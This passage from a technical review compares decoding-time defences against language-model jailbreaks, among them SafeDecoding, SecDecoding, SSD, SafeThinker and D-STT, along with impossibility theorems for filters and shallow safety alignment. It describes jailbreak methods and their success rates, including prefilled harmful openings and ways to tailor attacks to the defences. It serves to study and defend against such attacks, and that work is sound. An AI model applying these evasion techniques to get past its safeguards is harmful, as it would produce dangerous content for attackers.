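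The comparison has little to detect in fluent attacks, since a coherent story can remain intact after simplification. PAIR's prompts succeeded 4.9% of the time against both the full system and the branch that judges the request directly, so the defence against them still relied on a model recognising harmful intent in the prompt. Attackers who could refine their prompts against the full system succeeded between 4% and 22% of the time, depending on the method. Yin and colleagues did not test images, retrieved documents or agents that use tools.

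Neither backtranslation nor DoubtProbe provides a next-token rule. Backtranslation needs a draft response, which it accepts or rejects as a whole, while DoubtProbe accepts or blocks a prompt. The exact correction requires $h(s, x)$, the probability of a harmful ending after each candidate token $x$, and neither method estimates it. A defender could run backtranslation on every candidate at every step, but this would take 1,000 runs for a 200-token response with five candidates per step. Early in the response, backtranslation would also have to infer the request from a word or two.

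### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some researchers have tried to prove that the problem goes beyond the weaknesses of particular filters. The 2023 paper by Glukhov and colleagues concerns semantic censorship, in which a filter passes or replaces text based on its meaning. A blocklist is a syntactic filter because it looks only for certain strings.

Their first result concerns requests and responses that contain programs. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. But the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and they acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that judges most ordinary programs correctly, or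 one that rejects every program it can't verify.

The second result applies to texts of limited length and needs two assumptions. The model must be able to apply any reversible rewriting that the user specifies, and a rewritten text must count as forbidden if the original was forbidden and the user can reverse the rewriting. Suppose that "The gardener did it" is forbidden and "The weather is fine" is allowed. A user could instruct the model to swap these two sentences. A filter that checks only the text "The weather is fine" can't rule out such an instruction, so under the second assumption it has to forbid that sentence too. The same argument applies to every other allowed sentence, so the filter must forbid everything or allow everything.

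The proof treats any sentence that could be a coded spoiler as a spoiler. A practical defender can instead estimate how likely that is, and will usually conclude that a sentence about the weather has no hidden meaning. The proof's assumptions can also fail, since models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions. Glukhov and colleagues add that the strict result does not cover filters that use the prompt as well as the response, and that they did not consider methods that use a model's internal representations. A token-level defence can read the prompt, and some can read hidden states, so the theorem doesn't rule out such defences. Split goals and undecidable programs are still problems for them.

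Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to reach a different kind of limit. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the version they use, the solver must compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes, $p$ and $q$. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and extra processors are assumed not to help. The creator, who does know them, can first replace the exponent $2^t$ by its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. With the toy values $n = 77$, $r = 3$ and $t = 10$, the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 4, and $3^4 = 81$ leaves a remainder of 4. A solver without the primes gets the same answer after ten squarings. With realistic values the difference in effort is enormous.

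Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves time-lock puzzles in its prompts and follows the instructions locked inside. They prove that no filter running much faster than this model can tell these prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough, and that the filter lacks full access to the model's architecture and weights while it runs. Two further theorems cover slower and more powerful filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key.

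They also prove that for any model, there is another of similar speed, and a definition of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient output filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But the definition of harm is artificial. It is built around the hidden puzzles, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it while running. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a filter would fail to recognise, say, plainly worded instructions for a crime.

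These proofs show that certain models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that those models may behave in contrived ways. They argue that contrived weaknesses still deserve attention because attackers have exploited them before, as in a 2016 attack on Ethereum blockchain contracts that cost over $60 million and used a flaw that had seemed a theoretical curiosity. The theorems are a good reason to distrust any claim that a filter is guaranteed to work, but they don't estimate how often a real filter fails on a real model. DoubtProbe's reduction from 23.7% to 3.3% is consistent with them.

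The main theorem also depends on the filter being much faster than the model. A token-level defence that runs a second model of the same size at every step does about as much computation as the model it protects, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Such a defence can also read the model's token probabilities as it generates the response, which a prompt filter cannot. How much this helps depends on whether some feature of those probabilities, such as the chance of a refusal, correlates with the harm the defender wants to prevent.

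## Can refusals stand in for the missing goal?

Xu and colleagues' method, SafeDecoding, relies on a correlation between refusals and harm. The defender copies the model that needs protection (the base model) and trains the copy to refuse harmful requests. While the base model generates the first few tokens of a response, the defender compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each candidate token. The method treats tokens that are less probable in the copy as ones the attacker wants and tokens that are more probable there as safe, so the defender never has to specify $\mathcal{H}$.

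### Training the expert model

Xu and colleagues call the copy the expert model. For its training data, they collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, including fraud and animal abuse. The base model answered each request twice, GPT-4 judged whether each answer explicitly refused, and they kept only the refusals, which gives at most 72 pairs of request and refusal. Dolphin, an "uncensored" model in their tests, rarely refused, so they gave it a system prompt telling it to reject every request.

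Using public fine-tuning datasets would have been less work, but training on text from other sources changes a model's style as well as its behaviour, particularly in the first few tokens. The expert might then begin its answers differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and the comparison would include those differences too. Xu and colleagues add that the tokens the two models share could be ungrammatical or meaningless in context.

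They trained the expert with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Up to a scaling constant, a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. They used $r = 16$. If $d$ is 4,096, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000, which is less than 1% as many. Training took under a minute for each model. The expert keeps the base model's vocabulary, so the defender can compare the two models token by token.

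The training set contains no harmless requests, so it gives the expert no examples of when to answer.

### Choosing a token from two models

At each step, both models read the same prefix $s$ and rank the possible next tokens. SafeDecoding takes the top $k$ tokens from each ranking, using the smallest $k$ for which the two lists share at least $c$ tokens, and discards everything outside the overlap. The base model's list should supply fluent, useful words and the expert's list safe ones. Each remaining token $x$ then gets a score,

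$$\text{score}(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p'(x) - p(x)\bigr)$$

where $p(x)$ is its probability in the base model and $p'(x)$ its probability in the expert, both given $s$. With $\alpha = 0$ the score is the base model's probability, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the expert's. The default is $\alpha = 3$, which moves three times as far from the base model as the expert did. The other defaults are $c = 5$ and $m = 2$, where $m$ is the number of tokens to which the method applies. From the third token on, the base model writes alone.

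Here is an invented example. After a jailbreak prompt, the two lists share four tokens, and for simplicity no other token has any probability.

| Token | Base model | Expert | Score at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.30 |
| "I" | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| "As" | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| "To" | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

"Sure" drops from first place to last, and greedy decoding now picks "I".

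Xu and colleagues expect the base model and the expert to behave differently only on jailbreaks. Both should answer a harmless request, so either model's preferred token will do. On a jailbreak, the base model should comply and the expert should refuse, so $p' - p$ is positive for safe tokens and negative for harmful ones. This reasoning assumes that a token is harmful if the expert gives it less probability than the base model does. But the token "To" could begin a set of instructions or a warning, and its score falls from 0.03 to zero only because the expert gives it slightly less probability.

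The exact correction, which a defender could apply if the goal were known, shows how much the expert has to replace. That correction multiplies each token's probability by the first of these two factors, and SafeDecoding multiplies it by the second:

$$\frac{1 - h(s, x)}{1 - h(s)} \qquad\qquad 1 + \alpha\left(\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, they are equal if the expert writes exactly as the base model would with its harmful responses removed. Training on 72 refusals is unlikely to produce such an expert, because it makes refusals more probable, whereas the exact correction raises the probability of every harmless response by the same factor, including helpful ones.

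If the expert matched the exact correction, $\alpha = 3$ would overshoot, but overshooting can help when the expert is imperfect. Suppose a jailbreak partly fools the expert too, so that it gives "Sure" 0.55 and "I" 0.40, while the base model gives them 0.80 and 0.12. The expert on its own would begin with "Sure". SafeDecoding's scores are 0.05 for "Sure" and 0.96 for "I", so it begins with "I". Because it amplifies the change from the base model's probabilities to the expert's, it can begin with a refusal even when the expert's top choice is still harmful.

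The same amplification can go wrong on a harmless request. If the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "I" 0.25, and the expert gives them 0.50 and 0.40, both models would begin with "Sure" under greedy decoding. But SafeDecoding scores "Sure" at 0.30 and "I" at 0.70, so it begins with "I". The answer may still be good, since "I" need not begin a refusal.

### Scores below zero

The score for "Sure" is −1.30, which cannot be a probability. At $\alpha = 3$ the formula simplifies to $3p' - 2p$, which is negative whenever $p'$ is less than two thirds of $p$. This will happen often, because the expert is trained to lower the probability of compliant openings.

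Xu and colleagues write that they normalise the scores to sum to one, and do not mention negative values. Dividing by the total does not remove them. The four scores above already sum to one, so dividing by their total leaves them unchanged. This is always the case when the shared list contains all the probability in both models. If the list leaves out the expert's most probable token, the total can be negative, and dividing by it would reverse the ranking.

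Greedy decoding avoids the difficulty because it needs only the highest score. Sampling needs a rule for turning scores into probabilities, and the choice of rule affects how safe the method is. Setting negative scores to zero and rescaling the rest gives "I" 81%, "As" 19% and "Sure" 0%. Applying a softmax instead gives "I" 69%, "As" 17%, "To" 11% and "Sure" 3%. An attacker who made ten attempts would then have about a 26% chance of getting "Sure" at least once.

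One of their experiments hints at which rule they used. With top-p sampling, attack success rose as $p$ increased, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to sampling harmful tokens whose probability the method had lowered. If negative scores were set to zero, tokens with those scores could never be sampled. So either their code leaves such tokens some probability, or the harmful tokens that were sampled had positive scores.

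*DExperts* (2021), an earlier method for steering text with well-behaved and badly behaved models, does not have this problem because it adds and subtracts logits. The softmax that follows gives every candidate a positive probability. For the two models in the example, again with $\alpha = 3$, it would give "I" 91%, "As" 9% and "Sure" less than 0.01%.

### How well it worked

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models from 2023, all with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows attack success rates for three of them, without and with the defence. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and DeepInception hides the request in nested stories. SAP30 is a set of semi-automatically written attack prompts, and the last row covers jailbreak templates that people had posted online.

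| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolphin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% | 96% → 24% |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 98% → 40% |
| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% | 82% → 64% |
| DeepInception | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| SAP30 | 83% → 9% | 0% → 0% | 89% → 65% |
| Posted templates | 40% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 89% → 44% |

The Vicuna results are the most impressive. Of the six other defences tested against DeepInception on that model, five left the attack's success rate at 100% and one reduced it to 88%. But the samples were small. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each used 50 harmful requests, so a 4% success rate means two successful prompts, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

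The defence had little effect on answer quality or speed for harmless requests. On MT-Bench, a test of answer quality scored from 1 to 10, Vicuna went from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2 from 6.38 to 6.07. Generating each token took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama-2. In a second test with 800 instructions, Vicuna's answers scored slightly lower for helpfulness and depth, and slightly higher for clarity and accuracy.

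The expert alone scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench, a much worse result, because it tended to refuse harmless requests. This conflicts with the expectation that both models will answer when a request is harmless. SafeDecoding probably avoids most of the damage by using the expert for only two tokens and considering only tokens that both models rank highly. If someone asks about the largest star in the galaxy, the two models may share five of their top ten tokens. A refusal token that the base model ranks fortieth is then excluded, however probable the expert makes it. Xu and colleagues do not measure how much each feature contributes.

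The expert alone was also less safe than SafeDecoding. PAIR succeeded 18% of the time against the expert and 4% against SafeDecoding. The rates were 8% and 4% for GCG, and 8% and 0% for AutoDAN. SafeDecoding is probably safer because it amplifies the difference between the models, as in the example of a partly fooled expert.

Using the expert as a classifier to detect jailbreaks worked even worse. When Xu and colleagues tried this on Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded 98% of the time and AutoDAN 70%. The Llama-2 expert often ignored the instruction to classify a request and answered it instead. The expert's token probabilities therefore contained useful information about a jailbreak that its explicit judgement did not.

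One expert may also be enough for several related models, provided that they share a vocabulary. Xu and colleagues trained a "universal" expert from Vicuna on responses collected from different models, and it protected Vicuna, Llama-2 and Guanaco about as well as their own experts did. On Guanaco, GCG succeeded 20% of the time with the universal expert and 18% with Guanaco's own.

### When the base model has no refusals to offer

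SafeDecoding fails most clearly on Dolphin. DeepInception succeeded every time with or without the defence, and even plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 90%. The large drops for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR may overstate the defence's effect, because Xu and colleagues mark only the defended figures for these attacks as transfers of prompts made for Llama-2. Their conclusion that SafeDecoding significantly weakens the attacks on all the models is too strong, given the DeepInception result.

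SafeDecoding needs refusal tokens to be among the base model's top candidates, as they were on Vicuna under GCG. An uncensored model may rank them so low that the list of tokens it shares with the expert model fills up before reaching them. Restricting the choice to shared tokens keeps an overcautious expert from blocking harmless answers, but in this case it would also keep the expert from blocking harmful ones.

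A jailbreak could have the same effect on an ordinary model by pushing refusals far enough down the ranking. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *SafeThinker*, which presents a successor to SafeDecoding. When the base model and the expert disagree strongly at the start of a response, the search for shared tokens must go further down both lists, and the pool may dilute or exclude the expert's refusal tokens. Raising $c$ makes exclusion less likely but adds less probable tokens to the pool. In tests on Vicuna, Xu and colleagues found that results stopped changing much once $c$ reached 7, slightly above their default of 5.

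The objection did not prevent good results in Fang and colleagues' own comparison. They retested SafeDecoding on two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| | Llama-3-8B, no defence | Llama-3-8B, SafeDecoding | Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | Qwen2.5-7B, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7% | 0% | 42% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 17% | 0% | 28% | 2% |
| PAIR | 9% | 0% | 70% | 14% |
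| DeepInception | 23.2% | 0.7% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.56 | 5.80 | 7.01 | 7.01 |

These figures are fairly strong evidence that the method works on models its inventors didn't test, since Fang and colleagues were proposing a competing method. They also show a greater loss of performance on Llama-3, whose MT-Bench score fell by about 12%, more than under any other defence Fang and colleagues tested on that model. Qwen's score hardly changed.

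### Two tokens and then nothing

Xu and colleagues stopped after two tokens because applying the method at every step could make responses too cautious, and running a second model throughout would be slow. They thought two tokens would be enough because Zou and colleagues, who invented GCG, had found that an attacker only needs the model to begin by agreeing, with a word like "Sure", and it will carry on. A model that begins with a refusal should likewise keep refusing.

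This is a bet, and the harm probability $h$ gives a way to state the odds. Let $o$ be a two-token opening, and let $q(o \mid s)$ be the probability that SafeDecoding produces it. The base model writes everything after the opening, so the attack succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{o} q(o \mid s)\, h(s, o)$$

The defence can change $q$ but not $h$, so no setting of $\alpha$ or $c$ can bring the success rate below the smallest $h(s, o)$ among the available openings. If a response beginning "I am" turns harmful 10% of the time and every other opening does so more often, the attacker succeeds at least 10% of the time.

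In practice this floor is sometimes well above zero. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses (12.4%), the model rejected a harmful request and then agreed to it. They call such cases rare, but one in eight is a high failure rate for a safety measure.

In their example, a DeepInception attack asked Guanaco for nested science fiction stories in which the characters plan a weapon for an assassination. The response began with an apology and said that the model could not write a story with more than five characters. It then offered an overview of how characters in a layered story might discuss the weapon's design. SafeDecoding had made the response open with a refusal, but the base model generated the rest and refused the number of characters rather than the weapon. A search for refusal phrases would count this response as a successful defence.

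When Qi and colleagues forced the pretrained Llama-2-7B to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", 2.1% of the answers were harmful, compared with 14.4% for "I apologize" alone. The shorter phrase can continue without a refusal, as in "I apologize for the delay".

A defender could respond by raising $m$. In the Vicuna tests, attack success and the harmfulness scores did not improve noticeably beyond $m = 2$, but Guanaco's response shows that this need not hold for every model. A larger $m$ also relies on the expert in a situation it was not trained for. In all 72 of its training examples, the refusal starts at the first word, so none of them shows how to stop after the base model has already written half a harmful answer.

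An attacker who knows that $m = 2$ can also look for a prompt whose harmful response starts with two innocent tokens. Xu and colleagues foresee attacks tailored to their method and suggest choosing $\alpha$ and $m$ at random. That would make it harder to predict when the base model takes over, but an attacker with many attempts could still keep trying until the random values suit the attack.

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* relies even more on the opening of the response. It compares a prompt's gradients with respect to an agreeable token, such as "Sure", and a refusal token. If the comparison suggests an attack, the method forces the response to start with a refusal. This guarantees the first token but leaves the risk after it, $h$, unchanged.

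### Why safety training stops early

The bet looks reasonable partly because ordinary safety training makes the same one. Qi and colleagues call the result shallow safety alignment. They illustrate it with an extreme model that never writes the first token of a harmful answer but, given that token, always writes the rest. Writing $y_1$ for the first token and $y_{>1}$ for the remainder,

$$p(y \mid s) = p(y_1 \mid s) \times p(y_{>1} \mid s, y_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

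The model looks perfectly safe until somebody supplies the first token.

Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to the training data. Human-written training examples don't include answers that begin harmfully and then break off with a refusal, because people don't write that way. When developers reward the model for good responses of its own, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises what it would write after one.

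Their fine-tuning experiments confirm how much a model's refusals depend on the start of its response. Six steps of training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. They then repeated the attack with a penalty on changes to the model's probabilities, much stronger for the first five tokens than for later ones. The rate of harmful responses reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

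These results support SafeDecoding's choice to act on the first few tokens, but they suggest a limit. If fine-tuning on refusals also mostly changes those tokens, the expert and the base model will have similar probabilities later in a response, and the difference between them will be a poor indicator of harm.

An attacker can exploit this by writing the beginning of the response, which some interfaces and all open models allow. The two tokens SafeDecoding adjusts would then come after that beginning, where a refusal is much less natural.

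Training can affect later parts of a response if the training data covers them. Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery" examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came straight away. In the other half, the model saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to refuse from there, even in the middle of a sentence. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep it from refusing everything.

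| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on a test that compares its answers with an older model's. GCG still succeeded almost a fifth of the time, so depth did not remove the weakness to optimised prompts.

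SafeDecoding's expert could have learned from examples like these instead of plain refusals. Fang and colleagues trained an expert this way for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the attack supplied 10, 20 or 40 harmful tokens, the undefended model gave harmful responses between 68.5% and 81.5% of the time, and the expert alone did so 0.6% of the time at each length. Fang and colleagues did not report SafeDecoding's results under this attack, so we don't know how far its original expert falls short there.

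### Is safety training still shallow?

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) says that current safety training still changes a model's probabilities almost exclusively over the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to language models' tendency to continue a text consistently with what is already there. This tendency helps a defence once the model has started to refuse, but it helps an attacker just as much once the response has turned harmful. The paper notes that this turn can come well after the opening, so guarding only the first few tokens can be insufficient. The refuse-then-comply responses only partly fit this account, because the model abandoned a refusal it had already begun.

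Other researchers have changed the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents examples in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses at each position. Staged training produced an average suppression of 9.0 across three models between positions 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 for a standard form of preference training. The staged models also resisted supplied openings better.

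*ShallowDefend* has the model write an assessment of the request, then a decision, and only then a reply. The effect of training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The assessment gives the model more text to base its choice on than a two-token opening does. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so an attacker who could write that part of the response would still have some control over the rest. Training also made the reply itself more resistant.

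The evidence for shallowness comes from particular models and attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds studies of fine-tuning and of refusals inside networks compatible with the idea, but warns against concluding that safety as a whole is a filter added on top. A model's hidden states can also indicate harm that the model does not act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of responses and examined the hidden states there. These states separated harmful from harmless responses more clearly the further the response had gone, while the states at the response's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. SafeDecoding returns control to the base model after two tokens, before most of this signal has built up.

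## What do later comparisons between two models add?

SafeDecoding requires the defender to run two full-size models at the start of every response, and its shared list of tokens can leave out the refusals the method should promote. Later methods try to fix these problems with smaller experts, different rules for combining the models, or no expert at all. Other methods use an anti-expert, a model made to misbehave, and lower the probability of the tokens it tends to produce.

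### Borrowing the difference from smaller models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, fine-tune a small model to refuse harmful requests, measure how this changes its logits, and apply the same change to a large model. If $z_T$ is the large model's logit for a token, and $z_b$ and $z_e$ are the small model's logits before and after fine-tuning, the new logit at position $t$ is

$$\tilde z(x) = z_T(x) + \alpha_t\,\bigl(z_e(x) - z_b(x)\bigr)$$

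Unlike SafeDecoding's $\alpha$, the strength $\alpha_t$ changes from token to token. With the default settings,

$$\alpha_t = 10\,\bigl(1 - e^{-10 d_t}\bigr)\,e^{-0.05(t-1)}$$

The method computes $d_t$ by summing the differences between the small models' probabilities for a prepared list of tokens that occur in refusals, ignoring any token to which both models give a low probability. $\alpha$ starts at 9.9 if these differences total 0.5, and at 0.95 if they total 0.01, as they might on a harmless request. The last factor weakens the correction as the response gets longer.

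The difference between a model and its fine-tuned version can be informative even when fine-tuning fails to stop a jailbreak. Wang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on Xu and colleagues' refusal data and looked at the jailbreaks that still worked. In those cases, refusal tokens had become more probable in the first five positions, but not by enough to change the answer.

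In the main tests, Qwen2-1.5B (2024) guided two larger Qwen2 models, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 (2024) guided two larger Llama-3 models. All the larger models except Qwen2-7B were "uncensored" versions, whose safety training other developers had removed. The table shows average success rates over seven attacks.

| Target model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
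| Qwen2-72B | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90% | 71% | 12% |

SafeDecoding did badly on the two largest models, much as it did on Dolphin. SecDecoding may have done better because it adjusts every token in the vocabulary, so it can promote a refusal that the target ranks very low. Missing safety training can't be the whole explanation for SafeDecoding's poor results, because it did well on the uncensored Llama-3-8B. The scoring method searches for refusal phrases, which favours both defences because both make such phrases more probable.

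SecDecoding did less damage to ordinary answers than SafeDecoding. On Llama-3-8B, helpfulness fell from 4.37 out of 5 to 4.07 with SecDecoding and to 2.29 with SafeDecoding. The fine-tuning data may have helped, since SecDecoding's included 18 harmless questions with the model's own answers, while SafeDecoding's contained only refusals.

SecDecoding runs three models, which cut the speed of Llama-3-70B to 32% of normal. Wang, Liu and colleagues recovered the loss with speculative decoding. The small expert was already running, so they used it to draft several tokens at a time, which the large model then checked in one pass. This brought Llama-3-70B back to its normal speed and made Qwen2-72B about 1.5 times as fast as it was without a defence.

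Wang, Liu and colleagues also claim success on GPT-3.5, using the top five token probabilities that its interface returns. This result is hard to trust because four of the five rows in their GPT-3.5 table repeat the figures for Qwen2-7B exactly.

### Switching between shared and combined lists

A small expert may recognise a harmful request but be poor at mathematics. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) found this in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* when they used TinyLlama-1.1B (2024) as the expert for Llama-2-13B (2023) in SafeDecoding's formula. A large $\alpha$ spoiled the answers to mathematics problems, and a small one gave too little protection when the attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer.

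Their method, SSD, therefore changes its rule during the response. TinyLlama drafts tokens, and a mixture of the two models' probabilities accepts or rejects them. For each block of $b$ tokens, SSD computes the match ratio

$$\beta = \frac{\text{number of drafted tokens accepted}}{b}$$

A high ratio suggests an ordinary request, so SSD uses the tokens that both models rank highly, as SafeDecoding does. If the large model's top tokens are missing from that shared list, SSD uses the large model's own list instead. A low ratio suggests an attack, so SSD uses the union of the two models' top tokens, and a low rank from the large model no longer excludes a refusal. Every response starts with the shared list.

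The table shows success rates when the attacker supplied the first 10 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Model and tokens supplied | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 10 | 33.0% | 33.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 40 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| Vicuna-7B, 10 | 68.2% | 64.6% | 10.9% |
| Vicuna-7B, 40 | 65.8% | 65.2% | 14.6% |

SafeDecoding gave almost no protection, and Fang and colleagues found the same. With 20 tokens supplied, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded more than 80% of the time despite SafeDecoding. But the two methods also used different experts, so SSD's lead doesn't come from its switching rule alone. Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained SSD's expert, TinyLlama, on Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples, whereas SafeDecoding's expert was trained only on immediate refusals.

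SSD reduced the time per token by 11% on Llama-2-7B and 29% on Llama-2-13B. On Llama-2-7B, refusals of harmless requests with alarming wording rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, compared with 28.4% under SafeDecoding. Some loss in mathematics remained, as Llama-2-13B's score on school word problems fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

The match ratio is also an imperfect warning sign, because models can disagree for reasons unrelated to safety. Against GCG, PAIR and DeepInception on Vicuna, SSD did slightly worse than SafeDecoding, and Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect that this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna have different conversational styles. Raising $\alpha$ for the shared list from 0.4 to 0.6, which strengthens the expert, also increased the success rate of attacks that supplied 20 tokens from 5.5% to 8.2%. Wang, Zhu and Cheng attribute the increase to the mixture agreeing with the expert more often on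 some harmful requests, which keeps the match ratio high and makes SSD less likely to switch.

### Handing control to the expert

Fang and colleagues' SafeThinker keeps a full-size expert but stops combining the models when they disagree sharply. A classifier first labels each prompt clearly harmful, clearly harmless or uncertain. Those labelled harmful receive a fixed refusal, those labelled harmless go to an expert trained on recovery examples and ordinary answers, and both models handle the uncertain ones. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024), the classifier labelled all 100 PAIR prompts and 98 of 100 GCG prompts uncertain, and 152 of 160 ordinary test prompts harmless.

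For uncertain prompts, SafeThinker finds five tokens that both models rank highly and computes the cosine similarity of their probabilities,

$$\text{sim} = \frac{\sum_x p(x)\,p'(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x p(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x p'(x)^2}}$$

where $p$ is the base model and $p'$ the expert. If the similarity is below 0.2, SafeThinker outputs the expert's top token, even if it is not among the shared five. Otherwise it mixes the probabilities, with 20% of the weight on the base model and 80% on the expert. Like SafeDecoding, it does this for only two tokens.

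The threshold is low. In the four-token example used for SafeDecoding, the base model strongly favours "Sure" and the expert strongly favours "I", but their similarity of 0.29 is still above the threshold, so there is no handover. A handover isn't needed here because the mixture already gives "I" a probability of 0.58 and "Sure" 0.24.

The handover seems to do little in Fang and colleagues' tests. They tried a threshold of zero, which switches it off because the cosine of two lists of probabilities can't be negative. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR still never succeeded, and attacks that supplied ten tokens succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% at the usual threshold. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from giving most of the weight to a better-trained expert.

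The complete system did better than SafeDecoding. The PAIR attack never succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell by less than 3%, compared with about 12% under SafeDecoding. Prompts with encoded or otherwise disguised requests still worked 9.4% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Forcing the first token

If an expert mainly makes responses start like refusals, the defender could supply that start directly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, noticed that Llama-2-7B-Chat begins almost every refusal with "I", both on its own and under four defences, including SafeDecoding. Their method, D-STT, collects 72 of a model's refusals and counts how often each token comes first. It then samples the first token of every response according to those frequencies, and the model writes the rest.

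D-STT applies the same rule to every prompt without trying to detect attacks. The model can still answer harmless questions. When asked how to wrap a present, Llama-2 started with "I'm glad you asked!" and gave the instructions. As with SafeDecoding's two tokens, an attack can still succeed if the answer becomes harmful after the opening.

Gu and colleagues tested this on five models with 50 prompts per attack. ReNeLLM, in the last column, rewords a request and hides it in a task such as completing a story.

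| Model | PAIR | DeepInception | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (2023) | 88% → 6% | 100% → 6% | 100% → 46% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | 18% → 0% | 10% → 8% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) | 78% → 34% | 84% → 38% | 96% → 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) | 48% → 32% | 86% → 18% | 78% → 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | 12% → 16% | 8% → 10% | 74% → 44% |

The method worked well on the two older models but much less well on the newer ones. On Llama-3.1, it made no real difference to PAIR or DeepInception, since two more successes in 50 could easily be chance. Even on Vicuna, the benefit depends on the attack. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests with 100 jailbreak prompts collected online, forcing "I" reduced the success rate only from 85% to 70%, while forcing "I'm" reduced it to 38%.

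The choice of token matters as well as the interruption. When Gu and colleagues forced Vicuna to begin with "Hi", PAIR succeeded 46% of the time, about half as often as with no defence but far more often than with a refusal token. Forcing a longer opening on Llama-2 added little safety, while the drop in a usefulness score grew from 1.5% with one forced token to 11% with two and 24% with four.

D-STT also adds only 2% to the time per token on Llama-2 and 6% on Vicuna. False refusals rose by at most 2.4 percentage points on four of the models, but on Gemma-2 they rose from 12% to 20.8%.

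The same experiments cast doubt on how well SafeDecoding transfers to newer models. On Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, it often ended the response immediately. On Qwen2.5-7B, Gu and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded against SafeDecoding 50% of the time, whereas Fang and colleagues measured 14%. Their different scoring methods could partly explain the difference, since Gu and colleagues looked for refusal phrases and Fang and colleagues used an AI judge.

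An earlier method uses the model's own judgement in place of an expert. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding*, have the model evaluate its own output and use this feedback to compute a second set of logits. To balance the two sets, *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* counts how many tokens top-p sampling would keep under each. If the original logits keep $n$ tokens and the second set keeps $n'$, the coefficient that controls the balance is

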